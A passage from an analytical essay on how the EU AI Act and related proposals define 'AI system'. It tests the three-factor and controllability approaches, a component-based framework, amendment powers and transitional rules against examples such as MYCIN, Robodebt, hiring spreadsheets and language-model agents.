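Law professor Christiane Wendehorst and AI researcher Bernhard Nessler proposed a "three-factor approach" in a German law journal, according to the University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024). They then drafted the European Law Institute's response to the European Commission's consultation on the definition. The institute, an association that works to improve European law, submitted the response on 11 December 2024, according to its *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024). Unlike Schuett, they keep the term "AI system" and try to give it a workable meaning.

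The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) lists the factors:

1. the amount of data or specialist knowledge that went into developing the system;
2. the extent to which it creates know-how while it is running;
3. the "degree of formal indeterminacy" of its outputs, which is high when no formal rule can establish that an answer is correct.

MYCIN scores highly on all three. Its developers encoded hundreds of rules from specialists, the program works out a new line of reasoning for each patient, and doctors can reasonably disagree about the right drug. The definition therefore includes MYCIN, whose status is unclear under recital 12 of the AI Act. An agent built on a language model also scores highly on all three. The thermostat scores low on all three and falls outside the definition.

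Whether the chess program meets the second factor depends on the wording. *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU* (Wendehorst, 2024) described the factor as the amount of goal-directed optimisation or search at the time of use, and minimax performs such a search. The Institute's later wording refers to creating know-how, and a textbook chess program discards its calculations after each move. MENACE does no searching but builds up know-how with every game.

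The factors give different results for the hiring spreadsheet. It creates nothing while running, and the hand-weighted version contains little knowledge, but no formal rule can establish who deserves an interview. *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)* (Groß, 2025) gives a similar example of an indeterminate output, a credit rating that weighs income, payment behaviour and credit history. ELIZA gets the same results as the spreadsheet, since its script is small and no reply to a sad remark is formally correct.

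Each factor is a matter of degree, so these cases depend on how much of a factor is enough and whether a high score on one can make up for low scores on the others. The approach shows more clearly than the word "infers" what people disagree about, but it does not settle the disagreement over simple systems.

The factors can easily produce doubtful results. Groß, a lawyer who advises companies on the Act, cites a route planner that always finds the shortest route on a stored map as a program without goal-directed optimisation. But the planner has to search for the best of many options, so it would meet Wendehorst's version of the factor.

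He also uses a tax calculator as an example of a program with fully determined output. Robodebt resembles it. The law determined what each person owed, but the program applied a fixed formula that gave the wrong amount. Robodebt scores low on all three factors, so the approach puts it clearly outside the definition. The factors measure how much a program resembles AI, and a program that doesn't resemble AI can still do great harm.

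The Commission published its guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and kept to the Act's seven elements. Two weeks later, the Institute warned at its webinar that companies could misclassify simple tools such as spelling and grammar checkers as AI under the guidelines.

### Limited controllability

Meinel and colleagues propose "limited controllability" as a more workable sign of an AI system than technical complexity. They also used the COMPAS risk tool to argue that excluding simple software encourages evasion. Limited controllability is closer to the reason for regulating AI, because people worry about software that its makers and users cannot predict or correct.

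Agents fit the definition most clearly, because a developer cannot list in advance everything a language model might do with access to someone's email, and reading the model's billions of parameters would not help. A thermostat just as clearly falls outside it, since its owner can turn the dial or switch it off. ELIZA also falls outside, because its operator can edit every template.

Control varies from person to person. The employer can change any weight in the hiring spreadsheet in seconds, but the applicant cannot see or change the weights. If the definition depends on the employer's control, it excludes both spreadsheets, and also COMPAS if its developer can adjust the formula. If it depends on the control of the people affected, it covers all three, but also almost any program that an office uses to deal with the public, including one that prints parking permits.

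MYCIN's developers could read and edit each rule, and the program explained its questions, but the developers did not plan how nearly 500 rules would combine for a particular patient. Whether that is limited control depends on whether control means being able to change a system or being able to foresee what it will do. The same is true of the chess program and MENACE, whose makers understood the method completely without knowing the next move.

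A controllability test would also reward companies for adding controls, which is mostly good. An agent that has to ask its user before every purchase is safer, for example. But the company might then argue that the agent is no longer an AI system, so the company can stop testing and documenting it. The AI Act avoids this problem by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems instead of exempting systems that have it.

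The table sets out the verdicts, with Schuett's approach split into a law based on design and one based on capability.

| System | Design: learns from data | Capability: decides alone, with significant effect on a person | Three factors | Limited controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Outside | Outside | Unclear | Outside |
| MYCIN, with a doctor deciding | Outside | Outside | Inside | Unclear |
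| Minimax chess program | Outside | Outside | Unclear | Unclear |
| MENACE, Pegasus program | Inside | Outside | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thermostat | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Hiring spreadsheet, weights set by hand, automatic rejection | Outside | Inside | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hiring spreadsheet, weights fitted to data, automatic rejection | Inside | Inside | Unclear | Unclear |
| Robodebt's averaging | Outside | Inside | Outside | Unclear |
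| Agent built on a language model | Inside | Inside, if it can act without approval | Inside | Inside |

### Regulating the parts of a system

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, accept Article 3(1) as a way of deciding which systems regulators have authority over, but think it gives those regulators too little guidance on what to check. They want the law to focus on features of AI systems that do not change as products do. Their title compares these features to an octopus's three hearts and eight limbs, which stay the same while its colour and shape change.

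They name three such components, each with three issues for regulators. They drew on five interviews, more than twenty policy documents and their own experience of the field.

- **The decision model** consists of a forecasting model and a rule for acting on the forecast. The issues are whether the model suits its purpose, whether the rule is fair and has enough human oversight, and whether the training data are biased.
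- **Data.** The issues are privacy in training, privacy and security in use, and the transfer of data between companies and countries.
- **The interface.** The issues are honest design, accessibility and the protection of vulnerable users.

The split between forecast and rule is useful for the fitted spreadsheet, where the regression makes the forecast and the employer's cut-off is the rule. An unbiased forecast can still produce unfair results if the cut-off is badly chosen, so an inspector should check both. Tomić and Štimac find that the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias but gives little guidance on bias in the model itself. They also find that it does not explicitly require decision rules to follow ethical principles.

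However, the framework would do little to settle which systems the Act covers. The thermostat has data, a decision rule and a dial, while the hand-weighted spreadsheet has a decision rule but no forecast estimated from data. Tomić and Štimac say their framework complements the Act's risk classes, so whether the Act covers simple systems would still depend on the word "infers" in its definition of AI.

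The framework covers language models because they produce text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens and using a sampling rule to pick one, which makes them decision models under its definition. But individual token choices are the wrong level at which to regulate an agent. Buying a phone contract may take thousands of them, and the user cares whether the agent could complete the purchase without asking. The framework has no component for the tools and permissions an agent receives, although the question of human oversight covers part of this. Tomić and Štimac acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and mention infrastructure as a possible addition.

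They also argue that a clearer list of issues would make compliance cheaper, contrary to the common view that more specific rules mean more work. This is plausible for a company that now has to guess what regulators want, but they give no measurements of the cost.

### Who can change the definition

Any definition will need updating, so it matters who can change it and how easily. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the scope depended on a list of techniques in an annex. The Commission could update the list as technology changed, but only on the basis of characteristics similar to those of the techniques already listed. It could have used this power to clarify, for example, whether a weighted average counted as a "statistical approach".

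The final Act does not let the Commission amend Article 3(1), but it does let the Commission change several other parts through delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts within limits set by legislators. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period, and can also withdraw the power.

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it | Main limit |
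|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system, Article 3(1) | Parliament and Council | Full legislative procedure |
| Eight areas of high-risk use in Annex III | Parliament and Council | Full legislative procedure |
| Individual uses within those areas | Commission, by delegated act | A new use must be at least as risky as those already listed |
| Exemptions for minor tasks, Article 6(3) | Commission, by delegated act | Changes may not lower the overall level of protection |
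| Compute threshold of 10^25 | Commission, by delegated act | Changes must reflect the state of the art |
| Guidelines on the definition | Commission alone | Not binding |

Wendehorst notes that the Commission can add or delete uses in Annex III but cannot change its eight areas. The Commission can also add an exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if the evidence shows that people need the protection. It cannot remove the rule that a system that profiles people never qualifies for an exemption.

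These powers work well for the problems they address. If outdated models fill the list of those trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Commission can raise the threshold without reopening the Act. But none of the powers would bring a program like Robodebt under the Act. Annex III already includes systems that reclaim benefits, and adding more uses would not affect a program that does not meet the definition of AI.

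One reason for the difference is that the EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a law, and a law's scope is hard to describe as non-essential. A company would also find it hard to plan if, after it had spent two years building a product, officials could bring the product under the Act by adding a line to a list.

The argument for easy amendment is that legislation is slow. *AI as a challenge for legal regulation* (2023), an article on the Commission's original proposal, raises the question of how law can regulate technologies that keep evolving. The AI Act took more than three years to negotiate, and general-purpose models became a major public issue during that time. But the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, shows that legislators can move faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the EU published the final text on 24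 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Legislators had a strong incentive to hurry, because the high-risk rules would otherwise have started in August 2026.

The Omnibus postponed those rules and added two prohibited practices, but it did not change Article 3(1). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. She argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone worried about Robodebt could agree that the legislators missed an opportunity but want the opposite reform.

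Officials still influence the definition even though it was left to legislators. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the definition, and Stevens & Bolton's *Defining AI* (2025) notes that the Commission designed them to evolve. Before they appeared, Wendehorst wrote that the Commission had the greatest possible freedom in writing them, and that only they would show which software the Act covers. After lobbying by banks, the guidelines made it unclear whether the Act covers logistic regression, although recital 12 suggests that it does.

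The Commission can rewrite that passage at any time, and Parliament and the Council cannot block the change, as they could with a delegated act. A court can disregard the guidelines, but a company will probably follow them for years before a court considers its case. A vague definition that only legislators can amend may therefore give officials more influence, with fewer checks, than a precise list that officials can amend openly.

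Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, the state's Department of Technology must report each year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them. These reports should work reasonably well for updating a threshold, where the evidence is mostly technical. They would be less useful for deciding whether a law on AI should cover a hand-weighted spreadsheet, because everyone already knows how the spreadsheet works and the disagreement is about policy.

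### Systems already on the market

Even a perfect definition would not immediately bring older software under the high-risk rules. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, those rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market or in use when they start only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus moved this cut-off along with the starting dates, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses.

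Suppose two employers have identical hiring spreadsheets, and a court has decided that such spreadsheets are AI. An employer that starts using its spreadsheet in November 2027 can keep rejecting applicants with it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, but one that starts in January 2028 has to meet them from the start. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The Act's prohibitions apply to both old and new systems.

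The relief protects companies that bought or built software before they could know what the law would require. It also gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid updating them, even when an update would make the products fairer.

It is also unclear what counts as a significant change. The Act's recitals equate it with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A system from before the cut-off may never have had such an assessment, so if the first employer refits its system's weights to new data every year, there may be no original plan to compare the new weights with.

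The relief in Article 111 depends on a fixed date, so it does not help with later amendments. If the Commission adds a use to Annex III in 2030, a system released for that use in 2029 gets no protection, and its provider would have to rely on the Commission to include a transition period in the delegated act.
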